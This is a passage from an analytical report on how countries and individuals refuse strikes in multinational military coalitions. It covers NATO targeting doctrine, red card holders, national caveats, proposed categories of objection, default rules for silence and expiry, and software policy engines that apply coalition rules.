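# Refusals and dissent in multinational military command with AI: who objected, who decided and who answers for it

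## How countries and individuals refuse in a joint operation

Countries that fight together place their forces under one commander, but each keeps the right to refuse particular missions. The people who carry out those missions can also refuse, and may have a duty to when an order is unlawful. Software now complicates both kinds of refusal because it proposes targets, matches them to aircraft or guns and applies some national limits automatically. An objection may therefore have to be recorded before the operation begins, made within seconds or generated by a machine. No published trial appears to have tested pre-agreed grounds for refusal together with automated coordination in a real coalition. The available evidence comes from military doctrine, past air campaigns and research on related problems.

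### One strike, from nomination to approval

In this invented case, Country A leads a coalition and supplies its commander, Country B flies surveillance aircraft, and Country C flies fighter jets. Their enemy relays orders through a telephone exchange that also serves a town. Analysts from Country B think the coalition should bomb the exchange. The coalition follows *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, which means choosing targets and matching a response to each.

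Country B's analysts put the exchange on a list of candidates and describe where it is, what it does and why it matters. Intelligence staff at a higher headquarters check the work, and an officer there can object that the sources are weak or that this is the wrong building. The exchange then goes to a validation board chaired by the commander or a delegate, where the commander's legal adviser can object that it is not a lawful target. This is open to argument because the building has both a military and a civilian use. If doubt remains about whether a normally civilian object contributes to military action, the staff must presume that it does not.

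Other analysts pick a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the incidental harm to civilians and their property. If they report that the estimate is too high for the commander to approve, the commander must send the target up to NATO's supreme commander in Europe or to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body. NATO has no estimation method of its own and uses the American one. The technical data on a weapon typically stays with the countries that use it, so a partner that distrusts an estimate may be unable to check it.

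If the estimate is low enough, the commander takes the target to a coordination board, where national representatives may sit, and approves it. The exchange then goes on a prioritised list, which is a formal order to the subordinate commands to attack the targets on it. If the exchange were in a country hosting the operation, that country's representative could withhold consent at any point in this process.

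The air headquarters assigns the strike to Country C's jets. Country C keeps an officer in the commander's headquarters who decides whether it takes part, with advice from national legal, policy and targeting advisers. This officer can refuse immediately, and must refer the target to the government at home if it exceeds the authority the government has delegated. Country B also has such an officer, who could withdraw the surveillance aircraft assigned to watch the strike.

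The pilot is the last person who can refuse. Under the same doctrine, people at every level are responsible for obeying the law of armed conflict, and an attack should stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot who finds a crowd outside the exchange therefore has grounds to call off the attack.

The strike needs two approvals. In NATO, the holder of "target engagement authority" approves the attack for the alliance, and a separate holder of national approval approves one country's part in it. If the commander refuses, no country bombs the exchange. If only Country C refuses, the commander can offer the strike to Country A's jets instead. Giving a refused task to another country's forces is called reassignment.

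### What a country lends and what it keeps

The second approval exists because a contributing country lends its forces without handing them over. Military doctrine marks this difference by distinguishing command from control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian definitions. Command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Control is authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations the commander does not normally command.

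In NATO's vocabulary, "full command" exists only within national forces. The alliance's commander receives narrower authority, often "operational control", which is the authority to direct forces in specific tasks, usually within limits of time, place or function. Country A's general can send Country C's jets to the telephone exchange, but cannot override Country C's refusal or keep the jets if Country C recalls them.

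Governments have good reasons to keep command of their forces. Each government answers to its own parliament and courts for what its forces do, under laws that vary by country. Each country also interprets for itself which rules apply to an operation. NATO members, for example, disagree on when civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, and so on when forces may attack them. *Closer to home* (2021), an article on partnered operations, argues that domestic law, court decisions and policy play a decisive and underestimated part in making such operations comply with international law.

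Defense One's *In Coalition Ops, Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2019) observed that a country with no direct strategic interest in a mission is likely to commit fewer resources and accept less risk, including risk to its reputation and, in some cases, the risk of harm to civilians.

NATO members can adopt common doctrine while rejecting parts of it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) opens with a list of national reservations. In one, France declines to adopt a provision under which the supreme commander would directly task nuclear-capable aircraft in a nuclear operation.

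### From rules of engagement to the red card

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where, against whom and on whose authority military units may use force. The North Atlantic Council approves them for a NATO operation. *AJP-3*, NATO's doctrine for conducting operations, includes them among the political constraints on a campaign.

A national caveat is a limit that a country places on what its own forces may do in a joint operation. Country C, for example, might let its jets hit vehicles and weapons but no building that civilians use. Countries attached caveats to their forces in Afghanistan. Caveats are a nuisance to a commander who wants to assign any task to any aircraft. They protect the government that imposes them, but Defense One also calls them potentially important tools for minimising civilian harm.

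A caveat is a general restriction that a country normally states in advance. A red card is a country's refusal to let its forces take part in a particular strike or task, whether or not a caveat forbids it. Country C's officer might find that no caveat forbids an attack on the exchange and refuse anyway because the intelligence looks out of date. The difference matters for automation because a programmer can write "no buildings that civilians use" into software more easily than an officer's feeling that a report is too old to trust.

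The red card holder is the national officer with authority to issue the red card. Lawyers and intelligence staff usually advise the holder. In NATO's targeting doctrine, this officer's title is "national approval authority".

The role of red card holder developed in coalition air operations. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019), which draws on interviews with members of Danish red card holder teams, dates it to the preceding two decades of air interventions by NATO or by US-led groups of like-minded states. In these campaigns, a central American headquarters assigned targets to jets from different countries, and each jet's national team had to approve the strike before it could go ahead. A state that contributes a fighter jet now sends a red card holder team along with the mechanics.

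Precision weapons have expanded the red card holder's job because commanders now have more options in how they attack, and national mandates have become correspondingly detailed about which of them are acceptable, according to a summary of the article from Utrecht University. A team asks whether it is allowed to strike the target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the means available. Because of the second question, a country can use a red card to refuse a lawful strike for policy reasons.

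Danish interviews show how one contributor worked, and larger air forces may work differently. The wider movement of lawyers into targeting is easier to document. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* quotes a US Army lawyer who remembered his colleagues in the Second World War as "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger". It also quotes a former Israeli military lawyer, who said that lawyers in operational planning meetings were unheard of in the 1990s and that now the military "cannot move without them".

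### How much time the objectors have

The attack on the telephone exchange is an example of deliberate targeting. The staff know the target exists, have validated it, and either schedule the attack or keep it ready on call. Everyone in the story has a chance to read the file.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the staff did not anticipate, or did not locate or select in time for the plan. It is part of current operations, usually the current 24-hour period, and the commander often has to divert aircraft from other tasks. An enemy convoy that suddenly leaves the exchange would be a dynamic target. The legal questions are the same as for planned targets, but there is less time to answer them. AFCENT, the American air command for the Middle East, has said its operations centre works through such decisions in minutes.

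"Time-sensitive" describes a target's priority. The staff may have planned for such a target and kept aircraft on call, or they may handle it dynamically. Either way, the commander decides beforehand what qualifies, and the staff draw up a matrix showing who may approve each type of attack, under which rules and with how much collateral damage. In the sample matrix in NATO's targeting doctrine, the instruction for a loaded missile launcher within range of NATO forces is to "engage immediately with any available asset".

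The sample has columns for the approving authority, the rules of engagement, the permitted collateral damage and the standard of identification, but none for national caveats. The staff must know those too, but they learn them from national representatives. The nearest available jet may belong to a country whose caveats forbid the strike.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and proposes or ranks options for a human decision. In deliberate targeting, its main effect is to increase the number of targets. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 paper from the British defence think tank, describes Israeli systems that "bank" targets before a conflict in databases that track and update thousands of them. It also cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and a European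 general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. A red card team can easily consider one telephone exchange in a week, but several thousand targets are much harder to consider in that time, and the team has not necessarily grown with the list.

In dynamic targeting, software is useful for matching a new target to whichever aircraft could reach it. The red card holder then sees the pairing after it has been made and other aircraft have been committed elsewhere, so a refusal disrupts the coalition's operation more than it would have at the planning stage. For time-sensitive targets, software can compare a detection with the commander's matrix and alert whoever has the authority to approve.

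RUSI regards the seamless connection of any sensor to any decision-maker and any weapon as still more a vision than a reality. According to NATO's doctrine, the alliance lacks some of the automated tools for developing targets and relies on its members for them, so the software used to develop a coalition target may belong to one partner.

Some AI systems influence decisions without recommending anything. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a system that merges data from many sensors into a common picture for commanders, which influences what people decide by shaping what they know. An officer can dispute a recommendation to bomb the exchange, but it is harder to dispute a map that already marks the exchange with an enemy symbol, because nobody has asked for a decision about the map.

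### Four acts behind one refusal

Suppose Country C's jets never attack the exchange, and the coalition's log reads only "C declined". Quite different events could lie behind the entry.

Country C's red card holder decided, on the government's authority, that the country's forces would take no part. The commander cannot overrule this decision but can still reassign the task.

A pilot or squadron commander may refuse to carry out a strike that their country has approved. The refusal is personal and does not commit the country, which may send another pilot. Whoever refuses may face military discipline, and the usual defence is that the order was unlawful.

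**An adviser's objection.** A lawyer told the red card holder that the strike would be unlawful. The red card holder took the advice and stopped the strike, but the jets would have flown if the red card holder had ignored it. A deputy director of the operations centre told AFCENT that the commander is responsible for understanding the rules, national policies and law, and the legal adviser is the expert who advises how they apply.

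A policy engine, which is software that checks proposed actions against written rules, compared the exchange with Country C's caveat on civilian buildings and blocked the assignment. If the rule and the data are right, the block carries out a decision that somebody in Country C made earlier. If someone mistyped the rule, or a database wrongly lists the exchange as a hospital, the software blocked the assignment even though nobody in Country C had objected.

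How the commander should respond depends on which of these happened. If Country C has a policy against hitting such buildings, the commander can reasonably ask Country A to carry out the strike. If a lawyer has concluded that the exchange is not a military objective at all, that conclusion applies equally to Country A, and the commander needs to ask whether anyone should bomb it. If a rule was mistyped, it should be corrected. If the log records all of these as "C declined", the coalition may reassign a strike that it should have cancelled.

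### Who objected, and whose act it was

Attributing an objection means establishing who objected, in what capacity and on what ground. Capacity is easy to get wrong in a multinational headquarters. A major from Country C on the coalition commander's staff may argue loudly against the strike, but Country C has not refused unless the major holds its red card.

Attribution of conduct is a different inquiry, the legal step of treating an act as that of a particular state or international organisation under the tests in the rules of state responsibility. Suppose that Country C refuses, Country A's jet bombs the exchange, and Country B's aircraft supplied the pictures. Even a perfect record of Country C's objection does not settle whose act the bombing was, or whether Country B answers for having helped. Conversely, Country A's responsibility might be beyond dispute even if nobody can reconstruct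 why Country C pulled out.

An objection counts as accountable dissent if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a known author.
2. It states a ground.
3. It has a real chance of being heard.
4. It receives a recorded answer.

None of these requires the objection to succeed. If a commander listens to a lawyer's objection, disagrees, records why and goes ahead, the lawyer's dissent is still accountable. A refusal recorded only as "C declined" is less accountable, even though it kept Country C's jets on the ground, because it names no officer and gives no reason.

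The chance of being heard is the hardest condition to verify from documents. The Air Force JAG Corps' *The JAG in the Arena*, written for American military lawyers, suggests asking whether the process failed to get the lawyer's advice to the right people at the right time. A warning can have an author and a ground and still be useless if it reaches the commander after the aircraft has released the bomb.

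NATO requires its staffs to keep formal records of targeting decisions and the advice that went into them, but a record can include both without showing that the commander responded to the advice. The list of reservations in NATO's air doctrine has the same gap, though there it is minor and harmless. The list includes Sweden's objection that sorting aircraft into "generations" is misleading and could exclude qualified aircraft from NATO-led operations, but it gives no reply.

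## Agreeing the grounds for refusal before the operation

A log entry that reads "C declined" does not give the ground for the refusal. Before the operation, partners could agree on a list of grounds for refusal, called objection categories, so that an officer in a hurry can pick one.

No coalition appears to have fought with such a list, but governments normally notify the alliance and the other contingents of their official restrictions, or caveats. *NATO at War*, a 2009 conference paper about Afghanistan by Auerswald and Saideman, reports that NATO commanders have kept spreadsheets of these caveats since at least the Bosnian operations of the 1990s. The spreadsheets show planners which troops are available, but a commander who receives a refusal also needs to know the reason.

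### Eight grounds and who may use them

The table gives eight categories for the coalition that wants to bomb the telephone exchange. The cases are invented, and the right-hand column is a suggestion about who should be able to invoke each ground.

| Category | Invented example | Who may invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The enemy has stopped using the exchange, so it is no longer a lawful target. | Anyone who works on the strike |
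| Mandate | Country C's parliament approved the defence of a border, and the exchange is far beyond it. | Country C's red card holder |
| Place or type of mission | Country C's jets may not attack buildings that civilians use. | Country C's red card holder, or software that applies the caveat |
| Expected civilian harm | The estimate is under the coalition's limit but over Country C's. | Country C's red card holder, or a pilot who sees a crowd |
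| Doubtful intelligence | The latest picture of the exchange is three weeks old. | Anyone who works on the strike |
| Limits on data use | Country B supplied its pictures to protect troops and forbids their use in bombing. | Country B's red card holder |
| Political judgement | Country C is holding secret talks with the enemy and wants a quiet week. | Country C's government, through its red card holder |
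| Individual conscience | A pilot accepts that the strike is lawful but will not destroy a town's only telephone link. | That pilot alone |

Anyone can object on grounds of law or intelligence, because those objections usually concern facts that hold for every partner. If the enemy moved out of the exchange last week, the objection is equally valid whether a general or a junior analyst noticed. Questions of mandate and political judgement are for a government to decide, so a lieutenant who thinks the strike will embarrass the foreign minister should tell the red card holder, who can find out whether the minister agrees.

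The legal category needs two entries, "unlawful for anyone" and "unlawful for us". When Country C's lawyer objects, they may mean that the strike would be unlawful for any country, or that it would break a treaty or statute that binds only Country C. Goddard (2017), a barrister serving in the Royal Navy, notes that people often define "legal interoperability" as managing legal differences between coalition partners. A list helps with that only if it keeps the two entries separate.

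Several grounds for refusal arose in Afghanistan. Germany's mandate for the NATO force excluded the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation, so Germany could not distribute pictures from its reconnaissance aircraft if they might help that operation. Auerswald and Saideman explain that this could mean sharing the pictures with only some of the NATO force, or with nobody, because the Americans and the British belonged to both operations. At least one country would not let its troops serve beside those of a historical rival. An American officer told the researchers that one ally would not carry Afghans in its helicopters, even if they were wounded. It is unclear from that restriction alone whether the reason was law, security or politics.

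Individual conscience fits least well on the list of grounds for refusal. Research on caveats covers the actions of governments and contingents, so it offers little guidance here. The argument for leaving conscience out is that an army could hardly plan a raid if every pilot could choose targets by conscience. The argument for including it is that a pilot without this option may claim to doubt the intelligence instead, and staff will then waste time checking intelligence that is sound. Even if conscience is listed, a country could still discipline a pilot who refuses on that ground.

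### Written, unwritten and self-imposed limits

*Comparing Caveats*, a 2012 article by the political scientists Saideman and Auerswald, tries to explain why some contingents in Afghanistan had much tighter limits than others. It draws on interviews with about 85 senior officials and officers and compares Canada, France and Germany between 2003 and 2009.

Official caveats were written down and known to allies. Allies learned of unofficial ones when events forced a contingent to reveal what it would not do. NATO officials suggested to the researchers that this may have happened in Kosovo in 2008, during the violence that followed its declaration of independence. Officers also spoke of "soft caveats", which units in the field imposed on themselves because they expected a political backlash at home.

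Nobody knows how many limits countries placed on their troops in Afghanistan. NATO generals put the known restrictions at between 50 and 80. *Coping with Caveats in Coalition Warfare* (Fermann, 2018) mentions an eighty-page document in which NATO generals described 70. The totals depend partly on what is counted, and scholars have not agreed on a definition, as Fermann and Per Marius Frost-Nielsen complain in *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018). They propose measuring direct reservations against the coalition's rules of engagement, and treating limits on tasks and movement as indirect reservations. The second category includes cases that a comparison of rules would miss. For example, until 2008 France kept its regular combat troops in and around Kabul, where there was little fighting, so the force its rules allowed hardly mattered.

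Saideman and Auerswald explain caveats mainly by coalition government, in which each party can demand a condition in return for its support. Of the sixteen countries with the largest contingents, all above 500 troops, eight had coalition governments for at least part of the period, and seven of these imposed significant caveats, with Denmark the exception. The other eight were mixed, and there the researchers looked at the past experience of whoever was in charge. Canada loosened its limits in 2005 when General Rick Hillier, who had found them maddening as a commander in Kabul, became chief of the defence staff. Ray's doctoral dissertation, *(Somewhat) Willing & Able* (2020), instead traces caveats to national differences over casualties and the protection of civilians. Both accounts could be right, since the people whom institutions give a say ask for conditions that reflect their attitudes.

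The sample of sixteen countries is small, and because many of the rules were secret, the researchers could rate each country only roughly, from "tight" to "loose". Most of their evidence is about ground troops. For air campaigns, Fermann cites a comparative study of Libya in 2011, which found that the Dutch heavily restricted the use of airpower. *Varying Commitments* (2026), a conference abstract on peace enforcement, reports that there is still little research on how countries' reasons for joining an operation affect their willingness to use force.

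Even so, the findings should temper expectations of a list. Some entries will be concessions that a government made to win a vote in its parliament. A headquarters cannot persuade a contingent to drop these, because the political parties at home would have to renegotiate them.

### Choosing the rules for the list

With a closed list of the eight categories, planners can count the refusals of each kind and software can sort them without interpreting prose. The list also discourages vagueness. At a NATO summit in 2006, countries with geographic caveats agreed that commanders could use their forces anywhere in Afghanistan "in extremis". It was unclear what "in extremis" meant, so commanders could not plan on having those forces.

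The drawback of agreeing a list of grounds in advance is that somebody will have an objection it does not cover. When NATO changed its rules of engagement to allow more offensive operations, Germany did not block the change but attached "special remarks" under which its troops could use lethal force only against an attack that was under way or imminent. The remarks worked like an "other" box with free text. They preserved the agreement among the allies, but left a large contingent that would not carry out the operations the new rules were meant to allow. An "other" category is worth having if someone regularly reads the entries and turns the common ones into proper categories, because otherwise tired officers will tick "other" for everything.

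Deciding whether to require reasons for a refusal is harder. Reasons help the commander choose between finding other jets and finding another target, and they let others answer the objection, as accountable dissent demands. But a government may have a reason it cannot share, such as a secret source or secret talks, and if an explanation is compulsory, its officer will give a respectable but false one. Giving reasons also invites argument, and a small country may not want to debate its foreign policy with a large one during an operation. A workable compromise is to require the category of refusal but make the explanation optional, except when the refusal is based on law or doubtful intelligence. For example, if Country C's analysts think the building is a hospital, every partner needs to know why.

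The partners also need a default rule for what happens when nobody answers in time. The strike can proceed, it can wait, or the commander can cancel it.

In 2002, Canadian commanders in Afghanistan needed approval from home for any mission that risked collateral damage, which essentially meant telephoning whenever the battle group left its base. In 2004, answers from Ottawa sometimes took 24 hours or more. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, a Canadian who led the NATO effort in Kabul, occasionally had to find an alternative to his own country's troops while officials deliberated. After Hillier's appointment, Canadian commanders could generally act first and report afterwards, which one of them, Brigadier General David Fraser, described as "notification, not approval". French teams mentoring Afghan soldiers faced similar delays. According to several Canadian officers who spoke to Saideman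 and Auerswald, one team arrived about 24 hours late after a big prison break in 2008 because it needed permission from Paris.

The argument for proceeding when a partner has not replied is that a broken radio should not leave troops under fire without help. But silence then counts as consent, and a busy officer can "approve" strikes that nobody in the officer's country has looked at. Waiting does little harm when the target is a building, but if the target is a convoy that will be gone in five minutes, waiting has the same effect as cancelling. Cancelling best protects civilians near the target and a country that has not made up its mind. It also lets a partner block an operation by ignoring messages.

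It is probably a mistake to set one default for every question that goes unanswered during the operation. If Country C does not reply, its jets should stay out, and the commander can ask Country A. If the unanswered question is whether the exchange is a lawful target, the strike should wait, regardless of which country's jets would carry it out. The partners might agree to let a strike proceed without an answer when it defends troops under attack, provided each government has accepted that exception beforehand.

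Expiry dates force people to review old decisions, as Germany's parliament had to do every year with the Afghan mandate. Permissions should expire automatically, but bans should last until the government withdraws them. If Country C's permission to attack bridges lapses, the coalition may lose a useful strike, but if its ban on attacking civilian buildings lapses because a clerk forgot to renew it, its jets may do something parliament forbade. Bans still need review dates, or the list will fill up with restrictions whose purpose nobody remembers.

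The red card holder should be able to add a restriction immediately, but only the government should be able to remove one. Letting the military relax its own limits is faster. In Canada, senior officers made nearly all the decisions about caveats, and the rules changed soon after a new chief took over. But an unannounced change can leave elected representatives defending rules that no longer exist. In 2009, as attacks on German troops around Kunduz increased, Germany's defence minister removed some restrictions on offensive operations at a general's request. Members of the parliamentary defence committee were surprised to learn of it that July. The coalition commander should have no power to alter any country's restrictions, but the partners need a common procedure for adding categories to the shared list.

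Finally, countries must decide how much to disclose to their allies. Commanders can plan around a caveat only if they know about it before the operation, and more than one senior commander called unstated caveats "insidious". But countries also have reasons for secrecy. Many classify their rules of engagement, and an enemy who learns that a contingent never leaves its base at night can move then. Governments may also be embarrassed by their caveats. German officers told the researchers that Germany had no caveats, then admitted that its contingents faced several restrictions. A Canadian member of parliament who had stayed at a German base said its troops had to return before dark, but German politicians and officers denied it.

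A country could tell the commander what its forces will not do and keep the reason private. The commander can assign aircraft without knowing the reason. But if the reason were that the coalition's method for identifying targets is unreliable, the other partners would need to know, because they are using the same method.

### Moving the decision to an earlier day

Agreed categories are one version of the broader idea that people should make the hard judgements before an operation, while they have time to think. Burak Oktenli's 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, *The Hour That Worked*, takes the American strikes on Iran of June 2025 as its model. Seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri and dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine launched cruise missiles at Isfahan. The attack lasted roughly 25 minutes. The lead pilot over Fordow did not decide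 whether to attack it, which weapon to use or how many to drop, because planners had already worked that out, drawing on years of developing and testing a bomb for deeply buried targets.

Oktenli distinguishes a scripted strike like this from pre-delegated authority, where a commander on the spot has advance permission to use force within set limits. His point is that in both cases people exercise their judgement before the operation. He contrasts the June strikes with the much faster American campaign against Iran in 2026, in which, according to preliminary findings, a missile hit a school because the targeting data was about nine years old.

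He also answers two objections. The first is that a few fixed sites, watched for years, are much easier to attack accurately than a long list of targets generated in days. He agrees, but says this does not explain why no step in the later process required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. The second is that armies cannot plan most combat in detail beforehand. He accepts this too, and narrows his claim to say that, whatever the speed, others should be able to inspect a point at which someone exercised authority and checked the data.

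That is a sensible requirement, but the June strikes are weak evidence for it. They show that planners can settle nearly everything in advance when the targets are fixed. Oktenli says the operation produced "no recorded governance failures", but that would be unsurprising for one short raid on such targets, however the planners had organised it. It was also an American operation, so it did not test whether prior agreement can accommodate an ally's red card.

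In a related argument for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro says doctrine and rules of engagement should settle in advance how to balance the risk of missing attackers against the risk of killing civilians. For example, soldiers might have a report that links a threat to a white van, and then see a white van. If they hold back too readily, they will miss real attackers, and if they shoot too readily, they will kill civilians. No person or machine can eliminate both errors, so someone has to choose how many of each to accept.

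In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 white vans carry explosives. A cautious setting on the software flags 15 of these and 10 harmless vans. A looser setting flags 19 of them and 100 harmless vans. The looser setting therefore catches four more vans carrying explosives but puts 90 more innocent drivers at risk. A soldier cannot decide whether that trade-off is acceptable by examining the next van more closely.

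Santoro writes about the American military, which can in principle choose one setting for error tolerance. A coalition may need several. Country A, whose soldiers are at the checkpoint, might want a looser setting that Country C would never accept. If the partners share one system and nobody raises the question, Country C may find that it accepted Country A's tolerance for civilian deaths by connecting to the system. Partners should therefore declare their error tolerances beforehand, along with the category of expected civilian harm.

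The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt has proposed an "advance control directive", which a commander would sign to govern an autonomous system during a specified period when people cannot reach it or cannot react quickly enough. She models it on the advance care directives that patients sign in case they become unable to make medical decisions. Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow what they do.

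Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

- a description of the machine
- the conditions it needs
- the missions the directive authorises
- legal obligations
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine
- what the machine must record

The commander who signs must know the system thoroughly. More senior commanders need a good summary, and they accept ultimate responsibility for the system's use. Devitt presents this as a method to explore rather than a finished legal instrument, and notes that Australia, her case study, has not committed to it.

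Devitt's comparison with advance care directives suits refusals even better than it suits her own proposal. Patients began using these directives in the 1970s to refuse treatments they did not want, such as feeding tubes. Devitt's directive can also prohibit actions, but its main purpose is to authorise a machine to act. A caveat is closer to the patients' directives, because a government uses it to state in advance what nobody may do with its forces when it is not present to decide. A mistaken refusal can leave someone without help, but that is less dangerous than a mistaken authorisation, which can kill people who never agreed to the directive.

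### When the agreed answer no longer fits

All three proposals depend on the people who decide early foreseeing what happens later. But if an unforeseen situation is so new that a system trained on a great deal of data cannot handle it, Santoro doubts that a frightened person with seconds to decide would do any better.

The comparison is fair if the person has to identify the van, but less fair if the person only has to refuse, because someone can recognise that a situation is outside the plan without knowing what to do about it. A well-designed system could also stop and ask, but somebody would have to be there to answer. The operator Santoro distrusts also has "no more information than the system itself possesses". A red card holder may have more, such as a national intelligence report that nobody has shared with the coalition, and Santoro's argument against last-second overrides does not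 justify ignoring that report.

Fermann's *Regulation of the Use of Force in Military Organization and Coalition Forces* treats even ordinary rules of engagement as guidelines that soldiers must interpret with judgement and local knowledge. Agreed categories will need to be interpreted in the same way. For example, staff may have to decide whether "buildings that civilians use" includes a bus shelter with a machine gun in it.

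Facts can also change after everyone has agreed. Germany's caveat confined its troops largely to northern Afghanistan, which had been fairly peaceful. In 2009, American reinforcements in the south began to push insurgents north, and violence around Kunduz rose sharply. The caveat had not changed, but the north was no longer peaceful. Likewise, Country C might approve the attack on the telephone exchange on Monday, and by Thursday families who have lost their homes might be sleeping in the basement. Country C's approval would still be on file, but no one could rely on it, because Country C gave it before the families arrived.

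One protection is to make consent conditional on facts that someone must recheck. Country C could approve the strike only if the latest picture is less than 48 hours old, the estimate of civilian harm remains below a stated number and the exchange still carries military messages. If any condition fails, the approval lapses and the question returns to the red card holder. If the approval doesn't mention the age of the evidence, later rules on expiry or silence cannot make up for the omission.

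A government's consent can become outdated even if the target has not changed. After Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded Jacques Chirac as president in May 2007, French policy in Afghanistan shifted, and troops who had stayed in the capital moved to more dangerous areas. If the new president had instead restricted the French role, an approval signed under his predecessor could have sent aircraft on a mission he opposed. A change of government should therefore trigger a review of the list, even though most entries will probably remain.

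Devitt adds that consent must be informed. In medicine, misleading or insufficient information can undermine the validity of an advance directive, and she argues that a commander who signs after receiving only some of the relevant facts is not truly consenting. In a coalition, if Country A owns the targeting software and will not explain how it works, Country C's advance approval of the software's recommendations may be no more informed than a patient's signature on an unread form.

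She also acknowledges that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that considerable evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and people struggle to imagine all the choices they might face. She argues that machines are simpler than patients in one respect, because designers can limit what they do, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This consistency is reassuring only while the agreement is still a good one. Directives carry more weight when patients have discussed them repeatedly with experts, which suggests that partners should rehearse their list against difficult cases before the operation and revisit it during the operation.

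### How categories can hide dissent

An agreed list of grounds can also hide the real reason for a refusal. Country C's government dislikes the attack on the exchange because an election is three weeks away. Its red card holder selects "law" because "political judgement" would look bad if the log leaked. The coalition's lawyers then spend hours on a legal problem that does not exist, and the commander may call off a strike that Country A could lawfully have carried out. If this happens often, the lawyers will stop taking even Country C's genuine legal objections seriously.

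The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Country C's lawyer thinks the strike would be a war crime, but the government does not want to accuse its allies of planning one, so the officer selects "political judgement". The commander assumes the objection concerns only Country C and assigns the strike to Country A.

Officials may disagree about the true ground for a refusal. German interviewees gave Saideman and Auerswald several explanations for the detailed instructions to their troops: the defence minister was anticipating parliament's reaction, his own political position was fragile, or the chancellor wanted Afghanistan off the front pages. Each may have been partly true. A form for recording the ground should allow more than one answer, because an officer limited to one would record whichever came to mind first.

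The list of eight also lacks a category for danger to a country's own forces, although that was a major reason for caveats in Afghanistan. Canada's written guidance to Lacroix required approval from headquarters before any operation that might expose troops to a higher degree of risk. Avoiding casualties was the top priority for German officers. Under the eight categories, a country worried about losing a pilot would have to classify its objection as one of place, mission or politics. A ninth category would let countries state their real reason, though some governments would avoid using it because it is awkward to tell an ally that a mission is too dangerous for their own soldiers but not for the ally's.

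Other refusals are never recorded. A unit with a "soft caveat" avoids volunteering for night patrols, so nobody has to object. A country can also avoid a task by reporting that its helicopters are under repair. This may well be true, since the German contingent had few armoured helicopters and the researchers found that equipment and procedures could be as limiting as formal caveats. A commander who counts only recorded objections will think that such a contingent agrees with everything.

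Adding the question "Would this objection still apply if another country carried out the strike?" would catch the most serious confusion, though better wording will not solve every problem. Country C can answer yes without accusing anyone of a crime or revealing a source, and the commander then knows to re-examine the target before looking for another jet.

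## Putting national limits into software

Country C has told its partners that its jets may not attack buildings that civilians use. The coalition has to check every proposed target against that caveat. In Afghanistan, planners used spreadsheets for this. A policy engine does it automatically, before anyone sends an aircraft. It applies rules that people wrote, unlike a language model that declines a request because of its training.

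Companies already use policy engines to control what AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can do on a network. According to the technology publisher TechTarget, the engine usually evaluates each request before anything happens and can write a time-stamped log entry whether it allows or denies the request.

### How the software checks a strike

Suppose the coalition's planning software proposes that Country C's jets bomb the telephone exchange at noon tomorrow, using Country B's pictures to find it. The proposal reaches the policy engine with a list of attributes, the facts that rules can refer to. They include who owns the aircraft, what and where the target is, which weapon the jets will carry, how many civilians the strike might harm, and where each picture came from and how old it is.

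The engine looks for rules that match those attributes. The partners in this invented case have written three:

```
RULE 1, from Country C
IF   the aircraft belongs to Country C
AND  civilians use the building
THEN block

RULE 2, from Country B
IF   the strike relies on a picture from Country B
AND  the picture carries the tag "protection of troops only"
THEN block

RULE 3, from Country A
IF   the aircraft belongs to Country A
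AND  the newest picture is more than 48 hours old
THEN escalate to Country A's red card holder
```

Rules can conflict over the same proposal, so the engine needs a way to resolve them. The simplest method for a coalition is "any refusal wins", in which one block overrides any number of permissions. An escalation overrides a permission but not a block. Here rules 1 and 2 both block the strike.

The planners try again with Country A's jets. Rule 1 no longer applies, but rule 2 still blocks the strike because it relies on Country B's picture. The planners replace that picture with one Country A took three days ago. Now only rule 3 applies, and the engine sends the proposal to Country A's red card holder, who can approve it, refuse it or ask for a newer picture.

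"Any refusal wins" has therefore stopped two combinations of aircraft and picture but has not protected the exchange. Red cards have the same limit. In the software, this limit depends on the first line of rule 1. If a programmer left that line out, Country C would gain a veto over Country A's jets that no government had agreed to.

Another way to resolve conflicts is to rank the rules. Country C might forbid attacks on buildings that civilians use, except when the enemy is firing at its troops from one, and the exception has to outrank the ban. Ranking works well among one country's own rules but is dangerous between countries, because whoever sets the ranking can switch off a partner's caveat. It seems best to let each country rank its own rules and then apply "any refusal wins" to the countries' answers.

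The partners must also decide what happens when a fact is missing. If nobody has recorded whether civilians use the exchange, the engine should escalate the decision, because treating the blank as "no" would let Country C's jets attack it.

Finally, the engine logs the proposal, the facts it used, the rules that applied and their versions, and the result. With that record, someone can later tell Country C's real caveat from a typing mistake.

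### Research on coalition rules

Researchers have been building software of this kind for more than twenty years. In *Policy-Based Management of Coalition Domains using KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues (2002) presented KAoS, a set of services for defining coalition policies, finding conflicts between them and enforcing them. They demonstrated it for the Coalition Agents eXperiment (CoAX). DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded CoAX along with defence research bodies in the United States, Britain and Australia (Tate, Allsopp and colleagues, *CoAX*). The experiments modelled a coalition's command system as a network of software agents, to show that partners could connect their national systems quickly (Wark, Zschorn and colleagues, 2003).

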